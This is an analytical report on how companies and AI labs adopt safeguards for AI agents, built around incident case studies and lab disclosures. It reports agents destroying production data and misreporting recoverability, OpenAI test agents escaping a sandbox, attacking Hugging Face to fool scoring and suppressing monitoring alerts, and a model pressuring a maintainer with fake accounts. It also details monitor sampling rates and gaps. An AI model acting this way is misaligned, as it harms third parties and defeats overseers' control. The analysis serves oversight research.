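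Agents also need broad access to be useful. HTTPS doesn't change what a website can do, and a second login factor doesn't change which files an employee can open, so neither measure required anyone to decide what to forbid. Seccomp did require that decision, and six experts couldn't agree on what a 115-line program needed, even though the program did the same thing every time it ran. An agent's needs are harder to list because they can change from one run to the next, and a tight boundary could stop a support agent from doing its job.

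The history of multi-factor login is a poor guide to whether organizations will adopt human approval for agents' actions, because an employee confirms a login once and then works for hours, while an agent may ask for approval dozens of times in a single task. A second factor also does little to restrain an agent, which usually works with a credential that somebody has already approved.

Finally, agents can act on their own, so an agent blocked by its sandbox can try something else, including a tool outside the sandbox that the company connected on purpose. An ordinary program would crash or report an error, and a developer would investigate. A sandbox with one gap may therefore protect less against an agent than against a program that always does the same thing. Isolation is more valuable for agents than for most older software, but also harder to get right. Companies that build their own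 sandboxes are likely to leave more gaps than a vendor that can test one design across many customers.

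## Incidents and what was changed afterwards

If a company has put off isolating its agents because it doubts the danger, an incident should make it reconsider. In VentureBeat's June survey, companies with a recent incident or near-miss were more likely to plan a security purchase, but the product they buy may have little to do with the safeguard they lacked. Individual cases are more informative if the organization discloses what it changed.

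### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor. He had spent nine days building a web app on Replit, which supplies the agent, the database and the hosting. According to Fortune (2025), the agent told Lemkin he couldn't roll back the deletion, but he recovered the data manually.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database, which the live app uses, and that this "should never be possible". He also acknowledged complaints about the "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change the program. Apparently nothing in the software enforced the freeze, so the agent could ignore it.

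According to Masad's post, which NDTV reproduced, Replit started that weekend to separate development databases from production ones automatically, which is a form of isolation. Replit also promised easier recovery and a planning mode in which the agent can discuss changes but not make them.

Replit's is the clearest case here of an organization adopting the safeguard it had lacked. It was also an easy case because Replit runs both the agent and the database, so it could build the separation once for every customer, much as Cursor did with its sandbox. A company that connects an agent to its own billing database would have to create a second database, fill it with realistic records and keep the two in sync.

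The accounts differ on how serious the failure was. In Masad's version, given in an article reproduced in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, Replit recovered the data and the episode was not a catastrophic software failure. Neither account disputes that the agent could reach the live database. Masad announced the separation when its rollout had just begun, so his post is weak evidence that it reached every customer or worked as intended.

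### Amazon's outage and Meta's data exposure

In mid-December 2025 Amazon engineers let Kiro, the company's coding agent, change a system that customers use. The agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the system was down for 13 hours. This account comes from The Standard's summary of a *Financial Times* report based on unnamed sources. Amazon replied that the interruption was brief and affected only a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of its 39 regions. It blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI".

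The two accounts differ less than they seem to. The Decoder reports that, according to Amazon, the engineer had broader permissions than expected. An agent that works with an engineer's access also gets any permissions the engineer was given by mistake. Amazon is right that the engineer could have deleted the same environment by hand. But if the *Financial Times* is correct, Kiro chose to delete it, not the engineer, so both the loose permissions and the agent's decision contributed. Amazon has reasons to emphasize the permissions. It sells Kiro, and its leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

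The companies also disagree about a second outage. Amazon called the claim that another event had affected AWS "entirely false", but The Decoder quotes Amazon as saying that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", which suggests that there was a second incident.

Amazon said it had added numerous safeguards but named only one, mandatory peer review for access to production systems. Peer review adds human approval rather than fixing the permission scoping that had failed, though Amazon presumably corrected the faulty role as well. It makes some sense as a remedy, because a second engineer can stop a deletion even if the permissions are wrong again. It is also easy to introduce at a software company, where engineers already check one another's code. Once introduced, it takes up the time of everyone who has to review a change or wait for a review.

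In March 2026, an engineer at Meta asked an in-house agent to analyze a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to internal documents seen by The Information. The colleague followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours engineers could see company and user data they weren't authorized to access. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) reports that Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, and that other security problems had made it worse.

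The missing or broken safeguard was human approval before the agent posted. A sandbox would have made little difference, since the agent was supposed to read the forum and a person made the damaging change. Futurism's *Panic Stations* reports that Meta's spokesperson emphasized that the agent had made no technical changes itself and said the employee knew the advice came from a bot. That fairly describes the final step, but it doesn't explain why the agent could post unasked, or why one employee following bad advice could expose so much data.

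Meta confirmed the incident and said that nobody had mishandled user data. ComplexDiscovery notes that Meta gave no detailed public account. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta added an approval step, tightened access to the data or changed nothing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. Each agent ran in its own container, without direct internet access, and installed software packages through a shared internal service. OpenAI had left out the filters, standing instructions and automated reviewer it uses for customers, to measure what the models could do without them.

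Some of the agents still reached the internet, starting on 8 July, through a previously unknown flaw in the package service, according to OpenAI's technical report. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, partly by using passwords and keys that users had accidentally made public. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

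Isolation was therefore enforced. Permission scoping was weaker, because until early July many agents shared one credential for the package service. Monitoring covered the models' written reasoning mainly when OpenAI's staff used agents for coding. OpenAI told reporters that it had always monitored its "highest risk workloads" closely, according to Fortune (2026). Either OpenAI didn't count a hacking test with the usual safeguards off as one of these workloads, or it monitored the test less closely than it needed to.

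OpenAI had several warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to the hacking test and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- On 4 July, heavy agent activity crashed the package service. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it.
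- OpenAI repaired the service on 5 and 6 July and resumed the tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day, through a different flaw.

The June alert shows that more detection alone wouldn't have been enough. The tool worked and people investigated, but OpenAI had turned on monitoring without enforcing it, and nobody stopped the test.

OpenAI blames "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", including test problems that may have been impossible to solve and models that hardly ever gave up. "Unexpected" is hard to defend after the discovery of 5 July, and OpenAI concedes that early signals could have led it to respond sooner. OpenAI also said the agents were looking for the answers to the test. But METR found that within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any problem, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so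 that they could fool it. If METR is right, protecting the answers better wouldn't have removed the main motive for the attack.

Accounts of the detection also differ. OpenAI (2026) first announced that its own security team had discovered the activity. But according to its later report, Hugging Face disclosed a break-in by an unknown attacker on 16 July, OpenAI's tools flagged odd behaviour on its own network on 19 July, and the two companies connected the events on 20 July by comparing stolen credentials. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, puts the delay at about a week.

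### OpenAI's two rounds of changes

OpenAI's two responses in July were very different. In the first, the company removed the shared credential from new workloads, closed the flaws it had found and restricted what agents could request from the package service. These were narrow repairs to permissions and software, and testing resumed within two days.

In the second round, which began on 20 July, OpenAI blocked the hacking test entirely, required a microVM for every workload in that research environment, cut off outgoing network access and then removed the package service. By 25 July it had stopped all work with the model that had led the attack. It said these controls came "at the cost of research velocity". In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error, for two weeks (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical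 capabilities*).

OpenAI imposed the microVM requirement on the day it found evidence that its agents were responsible, so the technology was probably available already. It seems nobody had decided before then that all of this research had to use it. This fits the earlier finding that starting a microVM adds little overhead and that disruption to existing work is the larger burden.

The new microVMs don't address the main failure as directly as the network changes do. On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox, but OpenAI's network controls still blocked it from connecting directly to the internet. It got out through the package service, which every agent could reach because they all needed software. Isolating each agent more strongly would have left that route open. OpenAI seems to have recognized this, because its longer-term plan calls for two independent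 layers of network control and for isolating or replacing the services that agents share.

The plan also expands monitoring. Software now examines agents' reasoning and actions, and serious alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. This rule addresses the mistake of 27 June better than any new detection tool could. OpenAI says the expanded monitoring would have alerted its staff more than a day before the break-in, but it made that claim already knowing the details of the attack. The attorney general of California has since pointed to a more awkward disclosure, made by OpenAI in October, that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

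Hugging Face had to make changes too. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it replaced the affected credentials, restricted what could run on its servers and improved its alerts so that a serious one reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week. It also hired forensic specialists. This is an example of an externality, because Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests.

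### Whether the easiest remedy won

The remedies that the companies announced fall into these groups:

| Company | Permissions | Isolation | Monitoring | Human approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Planning mode without power to make changes | Separate development and production databases | None announced | None announced |
| Amazon | None named | None named | None named | Peer review for production access |
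| Meta | None announced | None announced | None announced | None announced |
| OpenAI, 5–6 July | Shared credential removed, requests restricted | Known flaws closed | None described | None described |
| OpenAI, from 20 July | Access to the model restricted | MicroVMs, outgoing connections cut off, package service removed | Checks on reasoning and actions, round-the-clock paging | Review before research resumes |
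| Hugging Face | Credentials replaced, limits on what can run | None announced | Faster alerts | None announced |

Organizations chose these changes largely because they were easy to make. Amazon added a step to a process its engineers already knew. OpenAI's first fixes left its research environment largely unchanged. Replit did choose isolation, but it had complete control of the platform. None of these fixes required an organization to rebuild someone else's systems.

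OpenAI's second round of changes is the exception, since it stopped valuable research. The simplest explanation is that the easy remedy had just failed, which fits the idea that organizations wait for information before making a disruptive change. But by then the incident also had an outside victim, and reporters, officials and customers were watching. That fits the idea that organizations act once harm to others has consequences for them. The failed remedy and the outside pressure came within the same two weeks, so this case can't show which explanation is right.

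### Missing boundaries and boundaries that failed

Replit lacked a boundary it needed, and adding one was the obvious response. A July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, was similar in this respect. The institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. According to the institute, no harm resulted.

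Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Without internet access, the model couldn't have contacted the maintainer. Telling it to be careful probably wouldn't have been an adequate substitute, because when the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked just as often after being told that the target was a real person with no part in the test. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may disappear outside a test.

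OpenAI had an isolation boundary, which the institute's test lacked, but its agents still attacked third parties. OpenAI could truthfully have answered in VentureBeat's survey that it isolates its highest-risk agents. The case therefore weakens the argument that companies would be safe if more of them adopted isolation. The outcome depended on whether the boundary covered the services the agents shared, whether anyone had tested it against attackers as capable as these agents, and what would happen if it failed.

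The sandbox was almost the only thing containing the agents, because the usual filters and reviewer were absent. OpenAI later ran its automated reviewer on records of the attack and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every run it checked. In another preliminary experiment, agents given the instructions and software that customers get were far less likely to attack systems outside the task, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI benefits from such results because it sells products with these safeguards, and the tests were designed after the incident. Still, safeguards weaker than the sandbox would plausibly have stopped some of what it missed.

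Sandboxes can still be useful despite this incident. OpenAI's agents were unusually good at hacking, had been told to hack, and worked for far longer than a customer's agent normally could. A support agent tricked by a hidden instruction in a ticket is a much weaker threat, and a sandbox with a short list of permitted destinations might well contain it. OpenAI's boundary also forced the agents through one service, whose records later helped investigators reconstruct the attack.

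### What case reports leave out

These incidents became public because an outsider, or somebody willing to talk to a reporter, revealed them. Lemkin posted about his database, unnamed sources spoke to the *Financial Times*, The Information saw Meta's internal documents, and Hugging Face announced that it had been attacked. This leaves out companies that quietly fixed similar problems and companies whose sandbox worked, leaving nothing to report. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants developers to log them systematically. Without such logs, the cases can show how an organization may respond to harm but not how often organizations respond that way.

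Outside investigators have also had limited access. METR and Redwood had three researchers at OpenAI for a total of six days. They looked almost entirely at events from 7 to 13 July and relied heavily on AI agents they describe as "often-unreliable" to read more than a thousand long transcripts. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR says no redaction affected anything important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

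*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) excludes the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and its planned remedies. Descriptions of what failed and what OpenAI fixed therefore come mostly from OpenAI. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits the instructions researchers gave the agents, so outsiders can't judge how much those instructions encouraged the attack.

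### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state sued under its laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, and also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major lab has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

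The suit could make OpenAI bear more of the cost of weak safeguards in three ways. Civil penalties would make an incident more expensive. An order to give up profits from the risky practices would reduce what a developer gains by testing quickly and cheaply, although it may be hard to say how much profit came from a model built only for research. A court could also order OpenAI to change those practices, and OpenAI would have to comply even if the safeguards cost more than it expected to lose without them.

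The earlier worked example shows how much liability might be needed. Isolation cost the company $140,000 a year more than it saved but spared outsiders $280,000 in losses, so it would become worth buying if the company expected to pay at least half of those losses. If the company expected to be held responsible for only one incident in ten, the bill for that incident would have to be five times the outsiders' losses to have the same effect. California's penalties would go to the state, so they could change OpenAI's incentives without compensating Hugging Face.

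OpenAI added the isolation in July, almost four months before the suit, so the suit can't explain it. The suit's influence would be easier to see at other labs, if they strengthened their test environments after a ruling without having had an incident of their own. OpenAI was already under some legal pressure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding answers about the attack.

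Liability could also discourage disclosure. Bonta's case uses OpenAI's own publications, including its report that agents had disabled monitoring and its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. A lab that expects its safety reports to appear in a complaint may publish fewer of them, or promise the public less. A rule requiring every developer to report serious incidents would reduce that temptation, because developers would also face a penalty for not reporting.

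## Predictions for safeguards inside AI labs, checked against disclosures

AI labs use agents to write code, run experiments and test new models, often before customers get those models. If integration work and private costs determine which safeguards ordinary companies adopt, they should have similar effects inside labs. Several labs describe their internal safeguards in far more detail than a survey answer allows, which makes this prediction easier to check. But the labs wrote most of these descriptions themselves and removed some details before publication.

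### Why labs may differ from other companies

Labs train models by trial and error, letting them run code in enormous numbers of disposable environments, so they already have the sandboxes that a company with one billing agent would have to build or rent. They also employ strong security teams, partly to prevent theft of their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Isolation should therefore be cheaper for labs than for most companies.

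Competition, however, discourages safeguards. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026), the company would have refused outright a year earlier to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, and Anthropic said it made its developers more productive. A lab that gives up this productivity may fall behind a rival that doesn't, so a sandbox that slows research can put a lab at a disadvantage even if it is cheap to build.

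A lab's mistakes can also do more damage to other people, as in the attack on Hugging Face. A lab that considers only its own losses when choosing safeguards may therefore ignore more harm than a company whose support agent issues the wrong refunds.

### Five predictions and what would count against them

The economics and history of computer security suggest five predictions about the agents that labs use internally:

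1. Labs review agents' actions afterwards before they start blocking actions. A program that reads copies of an agent's records delays nobody, while one that must approve each action stops work whenever it is wrong. If it wrongly stopped 1% of actions, about 63% of harmless 100-action tasks would run into at least one stop. Evidence that a lab blocked some kind of agent activity before reviewing it would count against this prediction.
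2. Labs restrict agents through existing accounts and access rules before they build new infrastructure. Agents that work in purpose-built sandboxes but still share credentials would count against it.
3. Measures that slow research or use a lot of computing power come last and have the most exceptions. A lab that imposed such a measure early, without being forced to, would be a counterexample.
4. Labs underprovide safeguards that outsiders can't check, because customers and officials can't reward what they can't see. The prediction would fail if inspectors found hidden safeguards to be as thorough as visible ones.
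5. Labs adopt more safeguards after incidents, new laws or outside reviews. It would count against this if safeguards stayed the same after such events, or grew just as fast without them.

The evidence already exists, so it can show only whether the theory fits known facts. Publication dates are also an imperfect guide to the order of adoption, since a lab may use a safeguard for months before describing it. And the few labs involved watch one another closely, so their choices aren't independent.

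### How much labs disclose and who checks it

The labs differ in how much they publish. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has an appendix of about eight pages on monitoring and blocking internal agents. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (October 2026), a safety report, has about one page on the subject, which leaves little room for sampling rates and exceptions. Page counts are a crude measure, and Google also assesses the risk of losing control of its model at length elsewhere in the report.

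METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, and it sometimes accepts a conclusion but not the reasoning behind it. Anthropic's February report argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

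Reviewers have worked under different terms. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a study of the agents they use internally. METR's report on the study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, states that redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing.

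Anthropic removed a great deal from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. The assessment concerns the speed of research, not safeguards, but it shows that reviewers can see plenty of evidence while readers have to trust the reviewers' account of it.

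### Monitoring came before blocking

Anthropic seems to have monitored its agents' completed work before it began blocking their actions in real time. It listed automatic monitoring of employees' Claude Code use in a pilot risk report in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and again in February 2026. An April 2026 update described real-time safeguards for the most autonomous internal uses, which relied on either a sandbox or a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic extended real-time blocking to its cybersecurity tests more generally only after the incidents it disclosed in July.

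Both of the earlier reports also list automatic checks on proposed code changes, which don't fit the predictions neatly because Anthropic later classed them as a way of blocking. These checks run when an agent submits finished work, so they don't interrupt it mid-task.

The April update gives unusually precise figures for coverage. One monitor read only the agents' output, including their written reasoning. For most employees, it covered all output from the most common harnesses and 5% from other tool-using agents. A second monitor also read the prompts. It sampled 25% of exchanges in which an agent in a common harness used a tool and 0.2% of other traffic that showed signs of tool use, and it read everything the first monitor flagged.

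An agent's chance of being noticed therefore depended heavily on its harness. Suppose an agent makes 40 tool calls in a less common harness, and the monitors choose exchanges independently at random. The first monitor would have an 87% chance of reading at least one output, and the fuller monitor would have about an 8% chance of sampling at least one exchange. In a common harness, both chances would be close to 100%.

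After the first stage flagged cases, a second stage filtered out likely false alarms, and researchers then read about 50 cases a week by hand. In two incidents, a model accidentally deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The first stage flagged both, but neither reached a researcher, probably because the filter focused on more serious dangers. That focus may be sensible when researchers read only about 50 cases a week, but a company would probably want to know if a model had accidentally deleted its customer database.

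In terms of the five degrees of adoption, Anthropic had switched on its blocking measures and enforced them for some agents, but it said it hadn't tested them against the catastrophic scenarios in the update, the danger that mattered most. It also said its model could probably get around at least one of the measures.

OpenAI also began by observing its agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of records of internal coding work in five months. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and none raised the most serious kind. The monitor also flagged every problem that employees reported separately, but this comparison can't reveal problems that both the monitor and the employees missed. OpenAI hoped that a faster version could eventually check actions before agents took them.

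Detecting a problem quickly doesn't guarantee a quick response. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites a case from OpenAI's own account in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours before it was stopped.

Google's early work followed the same order. In June, Google DeepMind (2026) described a prototype that had reviewed a million coding tasks after they ended.

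| Measure | Coverage | Exceptions | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors, April | Most employees; all output from common harnesses, samples of the rest | Training and most evaluations | Observes |
| Anthropic's sandboxes or blocking classifiers, April | The most autonomous internal uses | Less autonomous uses | Blocks |
| Anthropic's classifier for escape attempts, August | Internal cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Lower-risk training: not disclosed | Blocks |
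| OpenAI's internal monitoring, October | 75–94% of agent traffic from GPT-5.5 and stronger models | The other 6–25% | Observes; staff can stop a run |

The OpenAI range is METR's estimate, as reported in Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). It refers to traffic eligible for monitoring, so the share actually monitored could be lower.

The prediction holds only for safeguards that judge what an agent is doing. Sandboxes also block actions, but they follow fixed rules, and labs relied on them for training and testing before they had thorough monitoring of either. In April, Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors did not cover training or most evaluations. Training had separate monitors, but Anthropic warned that they might miss rare incidents.

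### Accounts, permissions and sandboxes

Many of the measures Anthropic listed in April as obstacles to a misbehaving model were ordinary company security. Employees log in with hardware keys on approved devices. Users of privileged accounts must log in again every hour, and a second employee must approve access to model weights. Anthropic designed these rules mainly to stop criminals and unsophisticated insiders, but they should also restrict an agent that works through an employee's account.

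Fortune (2026) reports that Google's plan for controlling agents similarly borrows heavily from methods companies use against disloyal staff, treating agents as possible rogue insiders.

But reusing an identity system doesn't ensure that agents have little access. At Anthropic, it became routine within a year for agents to have access that could bring down an internal service. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that, in roughly the same period, the company reduced the number of human and automated accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. Anthropic seems to have loosened permissions where they slowed developers down and tightened them around its most valuable assets.

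In training and testing, isolation came first, which contradicts the prediction. OpenAI ran the agents in its hacking test in containers, but many of them still shared one credential. Anthropic had typically run its training and evaluation workloads in isolated sandboxes, yet in April 2026 it was only beginning a company-wide effort that included cutting standing access and making internal services verify one another's identity.

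Labs probably built the sandboxes for reasons other than safety, since training requires huge numbers of clean, identical environments however well the model behaves. Isolation was therefore already part of the system, while giving every agent separate credentials was extra work. This fits the idea that safeguards spread where somebody has already done the integration. But ease of integration, like Rogers's compatibility, is easy to attribute to a safeguard once we know whether it was adopted.

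### Measures that slow research

Anthropic's monitor that read prompts as well as output sampled much less than the one that read only output. Reading prompts uses much more computing power, because a prompt can contain most of an agent's earlier work. Cost is a likely reason for the lower sampling, but the April update doesn't explain the difference or report what the monitoring cost.

Some of the exceptions were also in research. Anthropic's automatic reviewer of code changes mainly protects infrastructure, because researchers merge their code into the main codebase less consistently. OpenAI required microVMs throughout its research environment only after its agents had attacked Hugging Face.

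According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, after-the-fact monitoring still didn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computing clusters. By the end of August, Anthropic said it had extended this monitoring to most other internal use of its strongest agents. It was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protection.

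However, Anthropic took some disruptive measures early, and the incidents it disclosed in July can't have prompted them. In April 2026, it froze changes to its production training environments for about a month to rebuild the system that checks them. It flagged more than 10% of those environments for faults, such as tasks that a model could pass only by cheating. That month, it also began moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Researchers set aside some of their usual work, and product teams paused most new features.

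These measures count against the prediction, but they mostly protected Anthropic itself. Stolen weights or customer data would seriously harm the company, and faulty training tasks produce worse models. Anthropic acknowledges that the April effort missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. In four of those evaluations, models gained access to other organizations' systems because a partner had accidentally left the internet connection open. A company that weighs mainly its own losses would leave this gap, but so would one that simply didn't think of outside partners.

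### Gaps that outsiders could not see

Anthropic has filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone make biological weapons. Outsiders constantly try to defeat the filters on its public products, so a missing filter there would be hard to hide. But The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters didn't run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. These filters guard against misuse by people rather than against rogue agents, but the case is useful because it lets us compare the same safeguard in a visible place and a hidden one.

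Anthropic apparently hadn't noticed the gap, so the gap doesn't show that the company chose to save money where nobody was looking. Hidden safeguards may be weaker simply because fewer people discover their faults, even if the lab never chose to neglect them. The effect on the people at risk is the same either way, but the remedies differ. Liability would give a lab more reason to look for gaps, while outside testing could find gaps that a well-meaning lab had missed.

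Outside reviewers have repeatedly found such gaps. METR found the limited coverage at OpenAI, along with several vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but METR hadn't verified the fixes. At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent three weeks testing the monitoring of internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic fixed some of them and said none was as severe as those it already knew about.

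METR (2026) judged in its June progress report that models at the time would have great difficulty exploiting such weaknesses. OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had suppressed alerts, which makes METR's judgment less reassuring, although the disclosure concerns a different lab.

Finding gaps is still weak evidence that labs underprovide hidden safeguards, because a careful inspector will find faults in almost any complex system. A stronger test would compare the fault rates of hidden and visible safeguards, and the filters come closest to this. Judging labs by the gaps they disclose also risks punishing openness, since a lab that published nothing would look better. The blogger Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points to lapses, including unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, but he also notes that Anthropic revealed much that it didn't have to.

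Some secrecy is justified. Anthropic withheld details of its monitors' weaknesses partly because future models could learn about them from their training data. It also redacts its published safety plans but gives the full version to all full-time employees, the board and the trust that helps govern the company. Employees can compare the plans with what they see at work, but few of the people who receive the full version are independent of the company.

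### What incidents and reviews changed

Before the July incidents, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally checked only a sample of the records afterwards. In August it introduced a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment or signs of unexpected internet access. If it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk cybersecurity tests into stronger sandboxes and paused its riskier training for several weeks.

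OpenAI's incident contributed to these changes. Anthropic said that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted the investigation in which Anthropic found its own cases, and had also shown that it needed to strengthen the sandbox itself. This is close to the test proposed earlier for the value of waiting, but it is an imperfect test because Anthropic discovered its own incidents within days and had to explain them publicly.

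Outside review helped Anthropic find an incident that its own search had missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents. In August, while gathering material for METR, it came across records that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million records. A simple scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for Claude to read. The search found nothing else as serious.

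METR didn't discover the January incident, but the incident might have stayed hidden if nobody had asked for the records. The larger search shows that Anthropic could check a very large number of records when it had a strong enough reason.

Reviews may also influence how a lab judges risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. Five days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic said it based this on expected future models and its overall rate of progress, so the timing alone doesn't show that the review changed the company's judgment.

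### Disclosure rules in California and the EU

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage the risk of a model evading oversight during internal use. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state and regularly send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These reports and summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow.

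The EU's rules also give officials more information than they give the public. Under the code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on the safety and security of each of its most capable models. The developer has to publish a summary only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, just before the California law took effect. The timing suggests that the law affected what the company published. It is harder to tell whether either set of rules led a lab to isolate or monitor its agents more thoroughly, because the most relevant documents go to officials. A regulator could learn much by comparing a lab's confidential reports from before and after an incident.

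### Outside assessors inside the labs

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for placing assessors inside labs because testing a finished model can't show whether a lab's monitors cover all its agents or how staff respond to an alert. Apollo tests models for deceptive behaviour and hopes to do this embedded work itself, so it has an interest in the conclusion. In September 2026, leading labs promised to give outside assessors access like that of employees. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that this may achieve little if assessors lack access or resources, or if labs ignore their findings when making decisions.

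Anthropic acted first. *An update on independent evaluators*, published in October, announced employee-like access for six METR staff and compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November and named four organizations to assess how OpenAI's models behave and how well its safeguards and monitoring work: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's part is the most relevant to the questions here. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine OpenAI's controls during training, evaluation or internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an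 attempt. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo explain publicly what limited its work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff examine some of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one internal to OpenAI, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access. It pays for the computing but doesn't pay Transluce. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an OpenAI employee's.

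The limits on publication matter most for internal safeguards. OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can publicly list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, so readers will know about some of the gaps in the published results.

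In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged in September. Transluce's description supports that argument, at least for its part of the programme. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

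These arrangements could eventually provide a much better test of whether labs neglect safeguards that outsiders can't check. If labs do neglect them, assessors should find more gaps on their first visit than on later ones, because a lab that expects an inspection has a reason to prepare for it.

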